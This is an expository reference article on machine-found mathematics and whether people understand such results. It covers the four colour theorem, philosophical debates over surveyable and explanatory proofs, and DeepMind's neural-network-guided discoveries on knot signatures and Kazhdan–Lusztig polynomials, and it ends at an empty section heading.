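# Machine-Found Mathematics and Human Understanding

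## Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

A machine-found result in mathematics is a conjecture, construction or proof whose decisive step came from a computer program. Computers helped prove a famous theorem in 1976, and by 2026 language models were writing whole proofs for problems that had been open for decades. Whether such a result is correct is a separate question from whether anybody understands it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct, but that James Maynard of Oxford had found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it.

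The gap between knowing and understanding is older than AI, though, and a school-sized example is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### A small theorem and a program that checks proofs

If you cube a whole number n and subtract n, the results starting from n = 2 are 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. A conjecture is a precise guess that nobody has yet proved, and the natural one here is that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. The stronger claim that it is always a multiple of 12 is false, because n = 2 gives 6. A single failure of this kind, called a counterexample, is enough to disprove a general claim. Other claims only assert that something exists, for instance that n³ − n ends in two zeros for some n between 2 and 30. A construction proves such a claim by producing an example, such as n = 24, which gives 13,800.

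A proof is an argument that covers every n at once, and a statement with a proof is a theorem. Here is a proof that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6. Dividing n by 6 leaves a remainder r, which must be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Replacing n with r changes n³ − n by a multiple of 6, so it is enough to check r³ − r. The six values are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6, so the theorem holds. Nobody could reasonably doubt this proof, but it gives little idea of why the number should be 6.

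A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or the older Coq, that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. The user writes both the statement (for example, "for every integer n, 6 divides n³ − n") and its proof in that language, which mathematicians call formalisation. A small core of the program, the kernel, accepts a step only if one of a fixed list of logical rules allows it. Once the kernel has accepted the last step, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof and whoever or whatever wrote it. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a carelessly written statement can have an unintended meaning. Acceptance also does not require anyone to be able to explain why the theorem is true. Lean would accept a proof that checks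 each of the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6 as readily as a cleverer argument.

### The four colour theorem

Appel and Haken, who eventually settled the four-colour problem, trace it to an 1852 letter in which Francis Guthrie asked his brother whether four colours are enough to colour every map so that countries with a common border differ. The plan of the proof is not hard to follow. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. We can assume that exactly three borders meet at each corner. With N corners, F regions and E borders, Euler's formula gives N + F − E = 2, and since 3N = 2E, this becomes 2E = 6F − 12. The regions therefore have slightly fewer than six sides on average, so at least one has five or fewer.

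Alfred Kempe tried to finish the proof from there in 1879. He erased a border or two of that region and coloured the smaller map, which must be possible with four colours because the original map was the smallest exception. He then put the region back and tried to find a colour for it, swapping two colours in some part of the map if necessary. This works for regions with up to four sides, but Kempe missed some cases for five sides, and nobody noticed for eleven years.

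The repair replaced the single region with a list of larger patches, called configurations. Each patch must be reducible, meaning that a smallest exception cannot contain it, and the list must be unavoidable, meaning that any smallest exception must contain at least one of its patches. If both hold, there is no exception. Appel and Haken's list had 1,482 configurations according to *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), though *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives 1,936. Computers tested them. Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* puts the total at a billion cases, plus about 10,000 that people worked through by hand, with several small errors. The proof has the same form as the six-remainder proof but is far larger.

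Mathematicians were divided over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) retells Appel's memory of an early talk at Berkeley, where listeners over forty would not believe a proof by computer and those under forty would not believe 700 pages of hand calculation. Gonthier separates two complaints that were run together in those years, that programs contain bugs and that such a simple statement ought to have a proof that explains it.

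The first complaint faded. In *A new proof of the four-colour theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) announced a simpler argument that still used a computer but needed only 633 configurations. Gonthier then formalised the whole proof in Coq, including both the mathematics and the computation. A sceptic has to read about 30 lines that define maps and colourings and about 200 that define the real numbers. The other 60,000 or so lines, Gonthier remarks, "can be read for insight or even entertainment", but nobody needs to review them for correctness.

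The second complaint persisted. In 1998 Thomas, who had helped find the simpler proof, still wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), this kind of dissatisfaction keeps mathematicians returning to a solved problem. The new proof by Inoue and colleagues is far from the hoped-for one-page argument. It uses more than 8,200 configurations, about thirteen times as many as the proof from the 1990s, and no human needs to look at them. But the earlier proofs only showed that a map must contain one reducible patch (or a short ring of regions that serves the same purpose). The new one shows that such spots lie almost everywhere, in numbers that grow in proportion to the map, even in "flat" stretches where the regions average exactly six sides. Carsten Thomassen,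 who worked on the new proof, compared the patches to handles one can grab to start colouring, in Popular Science's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough in 174-year-old problem*. People learnt something about why four colours suffice from a proof with more cases, so the number of cases is a poor measure of understanding.

### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

A proof is surveyable if a person can take it in and check it as a whole. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four colour proof is not surveyable and that this changes what mathematics is. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, he starts from three features of proofs: they are convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The four colour proof has the first and third, but nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime. People rely instead on confidence in the machine, which rests on evidence about hardware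 and programs, much like a physicist's confidence in an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first in mathematics that people know from experience (a posteriori), and that the concept of proof would have to be broadened to include its proof.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In his view, an argument by a good mathematician or a computer can be a proof in the ordinary sense even if it is too hard for a reader to follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted the empirical element but denied that it was new, since anyone who trusts a long multiplication on paper is also trusting a physical process. Swart (1980) held that all mathematical truths are a priori no matter how people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Dag Prawitz later took a middle position, agreeing that the knowledge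 is a posteriori but arguing that a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

The critics have had the stronger argument about certainty. Gonthier's script still depends on a processor, an operating system, a compiler and Coq, so Tymoczko's empirical element remains (Yu and Jia mention a bug that for a while let Coq certify false theorems). But those components are used for thousands of other jobs and get far more testing than a program written for one theorem.

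Surveyability is also the wrong test of whether a proof gives understanding. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used the word loosely, sometimes for a glance over the whole and sometimes for a check of every step. They borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, which means that one can verify each step, and global surveyability, which means that one can grasp why the steps suffice. The four colour proof is fairly surveyable globally, since its plan fits into a few paragraphs. Swart remarked in passing that if this proof does not explain its theorem, then no proof by exhaustion does, however small. The six remainders support his point, because anyone can survey them in a minute and they still don't explain the 6.

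### What mathematicians want from a proof

The topologist William Thurston argued in his 1993 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the controversy "reflected a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. He compared it to people getting their first computer, printing the first 10,000 primes, and discovering that they did not want the printout. In his view, mathematicians' job is to find ways for people to think about mathematics, and a theorem is wasted if nobody besides its discoverer learns it.

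Thurston's best evidence was his own career. As a young man he proved a run of strong theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) and wrote them up in the usual formidable style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject. He blamed papers that only readers with his background could follow, and his own assumption that colleagues wanted answers rather than personal understanding (and some credit). He did not believe he had exhausted the subject. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people and gave many talks. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts, while for other parts the reverse was true. So almost no one may understand a correct human proof, and whether it is understood depends on the audience.

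Thurston was defending himself in the essay, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people who quote him tend to forget this. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had described his work on three-dimensional spaces as "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they answered him that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of his power should be careful about generalising from what satisfies him. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't explain what makes one proof more enlightening than another.

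A second proof that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6 starts by factoring it as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three whole numbers in a row. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 2 × 3 = 6. Most readers will feel that this proof explains the theorem and that checking the six remainders does not. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say which difference between the proofs produces that feeling.

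Mark Steiner proposed in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978) that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property of something in the theorem, so that varying the property changes the result. The property here is being a product of three consecutive numbers. With four, the same reasoning gives 24. But some proofs seem to explain without any such property. In *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* (2005), Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu examined Kummer's test for whether an infinite series converges, which oddly lets the user pick an arbitrary auxiliary sequence. Alfred Pringsheim gave a proof that was supposed to explain this freedom, but Hafner and Mancosu could find no characterising property that it depended on.

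Philip Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) looks at the whole body of knowledge instead of the single proof. For Kitcher, an argument explains if it follows one of a small stock of patterns that together yield as many conclusions as possible. Hafner and Mancosu also challenged this account, in *Beyond Unification* (2008). Their example is Alfred Tarski's mechanical procedure for deciding every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, order and basic logic. It is hard to imagine a more unifying method, yet mathematicians in the area look for other proofs because the procedure does not show them why a statement holds. This objection is important for machine-found results, because a solver that settles a thousand problems with one routine would score very well on Kitcher's measure but might not help anyone understand why the results are true.

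### Four levels of understanding

Since neither theory settles the matter, it is safer to ask what people can do with a result. The four levels below are specific to this reference, because the philosophical literature has no agreed scale.

| Level | What people can do | Six remainders | Three numbers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | Know that the result is correct | A program tests six values | Lean accepts the factorisation and two facts about divisibility |
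| Followed | Read the proof step by step | Six short sums | Three short steps |
| Explained | State the main idea and the role of each part | Six remainders cover all cases, but why 6 works stays dark | Three in a row always include a multiple of 2 and a multiple of 3 |
| Reused | Apply the method to new problems | Each new formula needs a fresh round of sums | Four in a row give 24, five give 120 |

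The last row is less clear-cut than it looks. Checking remainders is a reusable method, and thirty calculations are enough to show that n⁵ − n is always a multiple of 30. But the method gives no reason to try 30 in the first place.

A result does not always reach the levels in order, either. Thurston observed that experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Machine-found results tend to follow the usual order, starting at "checked", but often don't reach the later levels. A result is opaque if people have checked it but nobody can yet explain it. Translation is the work of moving an opaque result to "explained" or "reused".

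### Two hypotheses about machine ideas

It is still an open question how far machine results can be translated into ideas people understand. One hypothesis is that machine ideas converge on ones people can share. This might be true because the structure lies in the mathematics, where any good searcher will find it, or because language models learnt from human papers. The other hypothesis is that some machine results rest on alien concepts, which are abstractions that organise the result but have no short equivalent in human mathematics.

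Yu and Jia argue for taking the second possibility seriously. They say that the monster proofs of the past came with a hierarchy of lemmas that people could summarise, whereas machine proofs often have little visible structure, and that mathematics may one day divide into a part that humans can understand and a part that they cannot. They support this with theorems of logic showing that some true statements have no reasonably short proof in a given formal system. But such a statement may have a short proof in a stronger system. An unreadable proof may likewise become readable with a better concept, and the theorems don't rule out people finding that concept.

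*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) also asks whether human understanding will always succeed. It distinguishes the opacity of the four colour proof, which has too many steps, from that of a neural network, whose inner workings its user cannot interpret. Such a network can still write a proof that people can follow, and in some early cases human understanding seems to have caught up with the machine's result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians worked through the argument, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week others had adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a similar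 case, Erdős Problem 1196, in which people rewrote a model's solution and its key idea then gave a cleaner proof of a different conjecture.

There is some evidence for convergence when people restate the decisive step briefly, in terms they already had or could easily define, and then use it on new problems without the machine. The evidence would be stronger if people working independently found the same idea.

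The alien hypothesis needs stronger evidence than an unreadable proof. A proof may be unreadable because it consists of a billion cases with no further idea behind them, or because it is badly written. Stronger evidence would be a result that capable people have tried and failed to explain, while machines keep using whatever lies behind it to solve further problems. That would suggest that an idea exists and people are missing it. But the failure would have to last, because explanations can take decades to find. Fifty years passed between Appel and Haken's proof and the discovery that reducible patches lie almost everywhere on the map.

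## A neural network points to a theorem about knots

A machine can contribute to a theorem without writing a conjecture or any part of the proof. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on a large table of examples and used it to find out which quantities a theorem might involve. The team included mathematicians and researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford used the method to find and prove a theorem about knots. Geordie Williamson of Sydney applied it to symmetric groups, with results that took longer to explain.

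### The method on a familiar formula

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little until the formula's outputs are close to the known answers.

The method starts from a suspicion that two descriptions of the same object are related. Davies and colleagues illustrate it with solids that have flat faces. One description lists a solid's vertices, edges, volume and surface area, and the other is its number of faces. Someone who had never heard of Euler's formula could train a network to predict the faces from the other four numbers and then try it on solids that it had not seen. If it does better than chance, there is probably a relation to find. (If it does no better, a relation may still exist but be too complicated for that network.)

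The next step is attribution, a technique that estimates which inputs a neural network's prediction depends on. Changing only the volume or surface area does not affect the number of faces, so attribution should single out the vertices and edges. With only two quantities left, a mathematician has a fair chance of guessing that faces = edges − vertices + 2 (for a cube, 12 − 8 + 2 = 6). The mathematician then tests the guess on more solids and finally tries to prove it.

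The team used a simple form of attribution called gradient saliency. It measures how much the network's error changes when one input changes slightly, then averages the size of that change over all the examples. In symbols, the score of input i is the average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|, where L is the error that training is meant to reduce.

### Two descriptions of a knot

A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same when a knot is deformed. Juhász and Lackenby wanted to find a connection between invariants from two distant parts of knot theory.

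Their first invariant was the signature, written σ. To compute it, mathematicians take a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot, choose a basic set of loops on the surface, and record in a square table how often each loop winds around copies of the loops pushed slightly off the surface. Adding the table to its reflection across the diagonal gives a symmetric matrix, and σ is its number of positive eigenvalues minus its number of negative ones. Any such surface gives the same answer, which is always even for a knot. In four dimensions, the signature also limits how simple a surface with the knot as its edge can be.

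The other invariants come from hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. A hyperbolic knot is one whose surrounding space can carry this geometry with a finite total volume. Thurston proved that all knots are hyperbolic except those that wind around the surface of a doughnut (torus knots) and those that run inside a tube around another knot (satellites). Only one such geometry fits each hyperbolic knot, so any measurement of it is an invariant. Four of these measurements appear in the theorem:

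- The volume, vol, is the total volume of the space around the knot.
- The injectivity radius, inj, measures the tightest spot in that space. At each point, imagine a ball that grows until it bumps into itself. The injectivity radius is the smallest size at which this happens, leaving out the region nearest the knot.
- The longitudinal translation, λ, is a length. Inflate a tube around the knot until it touches itself. Its surface is geometrically flat, so it can be cut open into a parallelogram. One side is the longitude, which runs once along the knot, and λ is its length.
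- The meridional translation, μ, describes the other side of the parallelogram, the meridian, which circles the knot once. With the longitude laid along the real axis, the meridian becomes a complex number μ, and its real part shows how far the parallelogram leans.

### From 78 per cent accuracy to the natural slope

The team used SnapPy, a program for the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, to compute these and other invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. They then trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. On random knots held back from training, it predicted the signature correctly 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, and its errors were never larger than 2, the distance to the neighbouring even number.

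Attribution gave the highest scores to the real part of μ, the imaginary part of μ, and λ. A new network given only these three numbers did equally well. The learnt formula was no further help, and according to *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025), nobody could make sense of it "in human terms".

A plot of the signature against the real part of μ, coloured by λ, showed a clear but curved pattern. DeepMind's *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* credits Lackenby with discovering the quantity that straightens it, the natural slope:

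slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

Geometrically, if you leave the meridian at a right angle and walk straight along the surface of the tube until you return to it, you have covered one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the natural slope. It may not be a whole number, because you may return to a different point on the meridian. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, the natural slope is 0. The signature σ falls close to a straight line when plotted against the natural slope, which is roughly equal to 2σ. A linear model that used only the natural slope reached 78 per cent, the same as the original network.

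The signature and natural slope of the figure-eight knot can be found without a computer. This knot, which has the smallest volume of all hyperbolic knots (about 2.03), can be deformed into its mirror image. Reflection reverses the sign of both quantities, so both must be 0, and the parallelogram must be a rectangle.

A chiral knot, one that differs from its mirror image, gives a better test. The companion paper with the full proof, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), gives values for 12a52, a knot with 12 crossings. Its λ is 27.7228 and its μ is −1.2838 + 0.5145i, so |μ|² is about 1.913 and the slope is 27.7228 × (−1.2838) / 1.913, or about −18.6. The signature σ is −8, so 2σ is −16, which differs from the slope by about 2.6.

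| Knot | Natural slope | 2σ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stevedore (6₁) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| (−2, 3, 7) pretzel | −18.2 | −16 | 2.2 |
| 12a52 | −18.6 | −16 | 2.6 |

The gaps are small but large enough to cause mistakes. Halving the slope of 12a52 gives −9.3, and rounding that to the nearest even number gives −10 instead of −8.

### A conjecture that survived millions of knots and was false

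The first conjecture was that the gap grows at most in proportion to the volume. That is, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂

In a workshop talk, *The Signature and Natural Slope of Hyperbolic Knots*, Lackenby (2022) recalled that the team had verified the conjecture in millions of cases before disproving it. To find counterexamples, they built about 36,000 knots by repeating a woven pattern of four, five or six strands and joining the ends.

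The proof paper also gives a general reason for the failure. It considers a knot in which three strands run side by side in the same direction, and gives the bundle q full twists. Each twist lowers the slope by 9 but lowers 2σ by only 8 on average. After 1,000 twists, the slope is −9,000 and 2σ is −8,000, up to a fixed error. The gap keeps growing with q while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ can work. With two strands the gap would not keep growing, because each twist would lower both quantities by 4. For an odd number of strands ℓ, each twist lowers the slope by ℓ² and 2σ by ℓ² − 1 on average.

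Heavily twisted bundles are presumably rare among random knots, which would explain why the large samples did not reveal the problem. A similar construction disproved another guess from the plots, that σ and the real part of μ have the same sign whenever |σ| exceeds the square root of the volume. Twisting a bundle of two strands 17q times one way and a bundle of three strands 8q times the other way gives a slope near −68q + 72q = 4q but a signature near −34q + 32q = −2q.

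The theorem that Juhász and Lackenby eventually proved with their co-authors brings in the injectivity radius. There is a constant c such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Heavy twisting creates a very short closed path in the space around the knot. This makes the injectivity radius small and the right-hand side large, so the twisted knots no longer break the rule. For most knots the injectivity radius is not especially small. The data require c to be at least 0.234, and 0.3 is conjectured to be enough, though the proof gives a much larger constant. A refined theorem replaces the injectivity radius with a correction to the slope, based on the short paths that link the knot an odd number of times. The remaining error is then at most a constant times the volume.

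### Why the slope is close to twice the signature

The proof relies on a 1978 formula by Gordon and Litherland for computing the signature from any surface with the knot as its edge, even a one-sided surface like a Möbius band. Suppose the edge of the surface twists around the knot n times, counted the same way as the natural slope. Then σ equals n/2 plus the signature of a table of linking numbers between loops on the surface. The table has one row for each independent loop, so its signature cannot exceed the number of these loops. If there are few of them, 2σ must be close to n.

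The remaining step is to find a surface with few loops whose n is close to the natural slope. Davies and colleagues cut the space around the knot into tetrahedra, using points scattered through the space at distances proportional to the injectivity radius. Each point is surrounded by a small ball with volume proportional to inj³, and the balls don't overlap, so there are at most a constant times vol · inj⁻³ points. The number of tetrahedra has a bound of the same form. A surface that meets each tetrahedron in at most one triangle or quadrilateral cannot have many more loops than there are tetrahedra.

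Let n be the even number nearest to the natural slope. The curve that twists n times on the tube around the knot is about as short as possible, so neighbouring stretches of it stay well apart and it crosses each edge of the tetrahedra at most once. A simple surface can start from this curve. If n were very different, the curve would be longer and its turns would crowd together. The natural slope is therefore roughly the number of twists in a curve from which a simple surface can start, and the complexity of the rest of the surface limits how far 2σ can differ from it.

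### What the network supplied, and Davis's objection

People did most of the work, including most of the search. They chose the signature over several related invariants that closely track it, picked about a dozen geometric measurements, and generated the data with specialised software. The network provided evidence that the geometry predicts the signature, and attribution on the network narrowed the inputs to three. Juhász, Lackenby and their colleagues then found the natural slope, made the false conjecture, refuted it, and stated and proved the theorem. Whether this counts as a machine-found result depends on whether the decisive step was narrowing the inputs to three or the formula Lackenby made from them.

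In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) argued that the short list was a small contribution and that the paper overstated it. He divided the knot project into eleven steps and found that only two used machine learning. He wrote that neural networks do best on problems such as recognising images, which have thousands of inputs and no small group of them that settles the answer. The knot problem had twelve inputs, of which three mattered, and a simple formula connected those three to the signature. He thought that, with about three million examples available, conventional statistics would have been a more natural choice than a network with 200,000 parameters.

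Davis was less critical of the other half of the paper, on symmetric groups. He accepted that older statistics could not have replaced the network there, where the inputs are enormous graphs. But the researchers had designed that network around what experts already knew, and it performed much better after they preprocessed the graphs. He considered it "another analytic tool in the toolbox of experimental mathematics", a field that had used computers in this way for decades.

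He also objected to the title's claim that AI had guided human intuition. He pointed out that no teacher would try to build a student's intuition by reporting that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of a million examples, mostly because of three features. And since the paper was famous because of AI, everyone involved, including the mathematicians, had an incentive to play up AI's role. Davis acknowledged knowing very little about knot theory, and he did not dispute the theorem or its value.

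Later experiments support him on the size of the network. *KAN* (2024), which introduced a type of network that learns adjustable curves, repeated the prediction with about 200 parameters and 81.6 per cent accuracy. It also reports an unpublished finding by another group that an ordinary network with 60 parameters reaches 80 per cent. The real part of μ alone was enough for 65 per cent. The proof paper contains a hint that a simpler method might have sufficed. One passage credits machine learning with revealing the relation, but another reports that the signature and the real part of μ showed the strongest and most surprising correlation in initial scatter plots, which do not require a neural network.

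Oxford Mathematics had argued the opposite a few days before Davis wrote, saying that there are so many knot invariants that progress would have been difficult without machine learning. Lackenby later conceded something to Davis, without addressing him, by describing the technique as "fairly simple supervised learning" in the abstract of Lackenby (2023), *Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures*.

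Davis seems right that a much simpler model could have found the three inputs, but that doesn't mean somebody would have looked. Knot theorists had used linear regression before, for example to relate volume to other invariants, and had missed this connection. One possible reason is that KnotInfo, a public table of knot invariants, listed the real part of μ without its sign for knots with up to 12 crossings. Anyone who plotted those values against the signature would have missed the most visible part of the pattern, which is that the real part of μ and the signature tend to have the same sign. The network's advantage was that it could test a dozen measurements together without anyone first guessing the form of the relation.

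Attribution also has to be read with care. According to *KAN*, the original study found the imaginary part of μ most important, whereas the smaller network relied mainly on the real part. Both analyses pick out the same three inputs, which was all that Lackenby needed. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), a philosophy paper, uses the theorem as an example of a justified discovery made with deep learning, and considers the objection that saliency scores already amount to interpreting the network. If they do, the interpretation is very limited, because the scores show which inputs matter but not how they combine.

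Could a machine have taken the next step too? The researchers behind *KAN* had their networks produce explicit formulas. The most accurate was a tangle of exponentials, sines and tangents that predicted 84.0 per cent of signatures, slightly better than the natural slope's 83.1 per cent on the same test. Nobody would want to prove a theorem about it. When the researchers asked for a ratio of two polynomials, they got

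4.76 λ Re(μ) / (3.09 Im(μ) + 6.05 Re(μ)² + 3.54 Im(μ)²)

which looks a lot like λ · Re(μ) / |μ|². But they already knew which formula they were hoping for. When they let the networks look for any relation among 18 invariants, the networks recovered this one and two that were already known, but nothing new.

### Later use of the theorem and the method

The proof paper applies the theorem to Dehn surgery, a way of making new spaces by removing a tube around a knot and gluing it back differently. A fraction q/p describes how the tube is glued back. Most fractions give another hyperbolic space, and the exceptions must lie within 6/|p| of minus the natural slope. Since the slope is usually close to 2σ, the signature can now be used to predict roughly where the exceptions are. For the (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot, the exceptional fractions 16, 17, 18, 37/2, 19 and 20 lie close to 18.2, which is minus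 the slope, and to 16, which is −2σ. The researchers believed this pattern had not been noticed before. They also used the slope to limit how simple a surface bounded by the knot can be in four dimensions, apparently the first information of that kind from hyperbolic geometry.

Theorems by other people that build on the natural slope are hard to find, but the method has spread more widely. Grünbaum (2022), in *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning*, combined linear regression with neural networks to look for relations between other knot invariants, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) teaches the knot discovery step by step. Still, in its discussion of saliency, *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) mentions only the two cases from the 2021 paper and says that further examples leading to new conjectures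 and theorems would be very interesting.

On the four-level scale, the knot theorem reached "explained" as soon as it had a proof, because people wrote the proof and can state its main idea in a few sentences. It has only partly reached "reused", mostly through its authors' own applications. The trained network is still opaque, but very little seems to be hidden in it, since the natural slope alone predicts the signature equally well. This is modest evidence that machine ideas converge on ones people can share. The theorem doesn't explain why the gap is usually so small. Its authors conjecture that for almost all knots the gap grows only like the square root of the volume, as if the signs of the eigenvalues behind the signature were independent coin flips.

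## Patterns that took longer to explain: symmetric groups and elliptic curves

Juhász and Lackenby had a proof of their knot theorem when they announced it. Geordie Williamson's project on symmetric groups, reported in the same 2021 paper, produced a formula that worked in every case tested, but nobody could prove its most important form. A year later, machine-learning experiments in number theory led to the discovery of an unexpected wave pattern in elliptic curves. Mathematicians have since explained part of each pattern, though in both cases not quite the part they started with.

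### Permutations and Bruhat intervals

A permutation is a reordering of a list, and the symmetric group Sₙ consists of all permutations of 1, 2, …, n. S₃ has six: 123, 213, 132, 231, 312 and 321. The length of a permutation is the number of pairs that are in the wrong order. For example, 123 has length 0, 231 has length 2 (2 and 3 both come before 1), and 321 has length 3.

The Bruhat graph has an arrow from one permutation to another if swapping two entries turns the first into the second and increases the length. For S₃, the graph has nine arrows. Eight raise the length by 1, and one goes directly from 123 to 321. The Bruhat interval [x, y] consists of all permutations on the paths from x up to y, together with the arrows between them. For example, [123, 231] contains 123, 213, 132 and 231, which form a diamond with one permutation at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top. The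 interval [213, 321] contains 213, 231, 312 and 321. It is also a diamond, so the two intervals are identical once the labels are removed.

In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig attached a polynomial P(q) to every such interval. They worked in an algebra where each swap s of two neighbours satisfies (Tₛ − q)(Tₛ + 1) = 0. When q = 1, this means that doing the swap twice changes nothing, as in the ordinary group. The algebra has an obvious basis with one element for each permutation, and a second basis that stays the same under a symmetry exchanging q and 1/q. Up to a power of q, the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials are the coefficients that express the second basis in terms of the first. Goertzen, Lacabanne and colleagues (2026), in *Webs and exponentially large mu-coefficients*, list uses that include building representations of symmetric groups and measuring the local geometry of curved spaces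 called Schubert varieties.

In S₃ every one of these polynomials is 1, so the smallest interesting example is in S₄. The interval [1324, 3412] contains ten permutations, in rows of one, four, four and one, and its polynomial is 1 + q. For intervals of this height in symmetric groups, the coefficient of q is the number of arrows that leave the bottom, minus 3. Four arrows leave 1324, so the coefficient is 4 − 3 = 1. S₃ itself has the same height, but only three arrows leave 123, so the coefficient is 0.

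Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured in the 1980s that two intervals with the same unlabelled shape always have the same polynomial, even though the standard way of computing the polynomial uses the permutations themselves. This combinatorial invariance conjecture doesn't specify which features of the shape to look at, and most intervals with interesting polynomials are far too large to study by eye.

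### The hypercube decomposition

Davies and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the polynomial from the unlabelled interval. Such a network attaches a list of numbers to each vertex, repeatedly updates each list using those of the neighbouring vertices, and then combines the lists into a prediction. Their network was reasonably accurate on whole intervals and much more accurate on a subgraph suggested by earlier work on the conjecture. This was evidence that the interval's shape determines the polynomial, but it did not suggest a formula.

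The researchers got the hint from attribution. They extracted the part of each graph that the prediction depended on most, restored the labels, and counted the kinds of swaps its arrows represented. Swaps involving the first or last of the n items were more common than in the graphs as a whole, and swaps of neighbouring items were less common. The result held up when they retrained the network ten times. They had not given the network any labels, and the labels can't be recovered from the graph's shape. It also wasn't obvious why the first and last items should be special.

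Thinking about this led Williamson and his colleagues to cut each interval into two parts. In S₃, one part consists of the permutations that keep 3 in last place, 123 and 213. This pair forms a copy of an interval in the smaller group S₂, and every arrow that leaves it moves the 3. Two such arrows go from 213 to 231 and 312, and these three permutations form a square with 321. In larger groups, the arrows out of the smaller interval span cubes of higher dimension, which is why the construction is called a hypercube decomposition.

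The companion paper by Blundell, Buesing, Davies, Veličković and Williamson, *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2021), uses the geometry of Schubert varieties to prove that this particular decomposition gives the polynomial. The formula has one term from the polynomials of smaller intervals, which a computer can work out first, and one from the hypercubes. But finding the decomposition requires knowing where the largest entry is, which depends on the labels, and the conjecture rules out using them.

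One possible way around this is to define a hypercube decomposition purely by its shape, without mentioning permutations. Every interval then has at least one such decomposition and may have several, only some of which come from the position of the largest entry. Williamson and his colleagues conjectured that the formula gives the right polynomial for all of them. If they are right, one could compute the polynomial from any hypercube decomposition of the unlabelled interval, which would prove combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups.

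They tested this on all of the roughly three million intervals in the groups up to S₇ and on more than 130,000 intervals of different shapes from S₈ and S₉, and found no exception. That is a large test, but the first knot conjecture in the same paper also held for millions of examples and was false. Similarly, people long believed that μ, the coefficient of the highest-degree term the theory permits in a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, was always 0 or 1. Timothy McLarnan and Gregory Warrington disproved this in 2002, and one of their counterexamples is in S₁₀, just beyond the largest groups in the 2021 test. Goertzen and colleagues have now shown that μ grows at least exponentially. In their examples, it reaches 2 in S₃₀, 4 in S₄₈ and 8 in S₆₆.

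### Partial results and an AI-written proof

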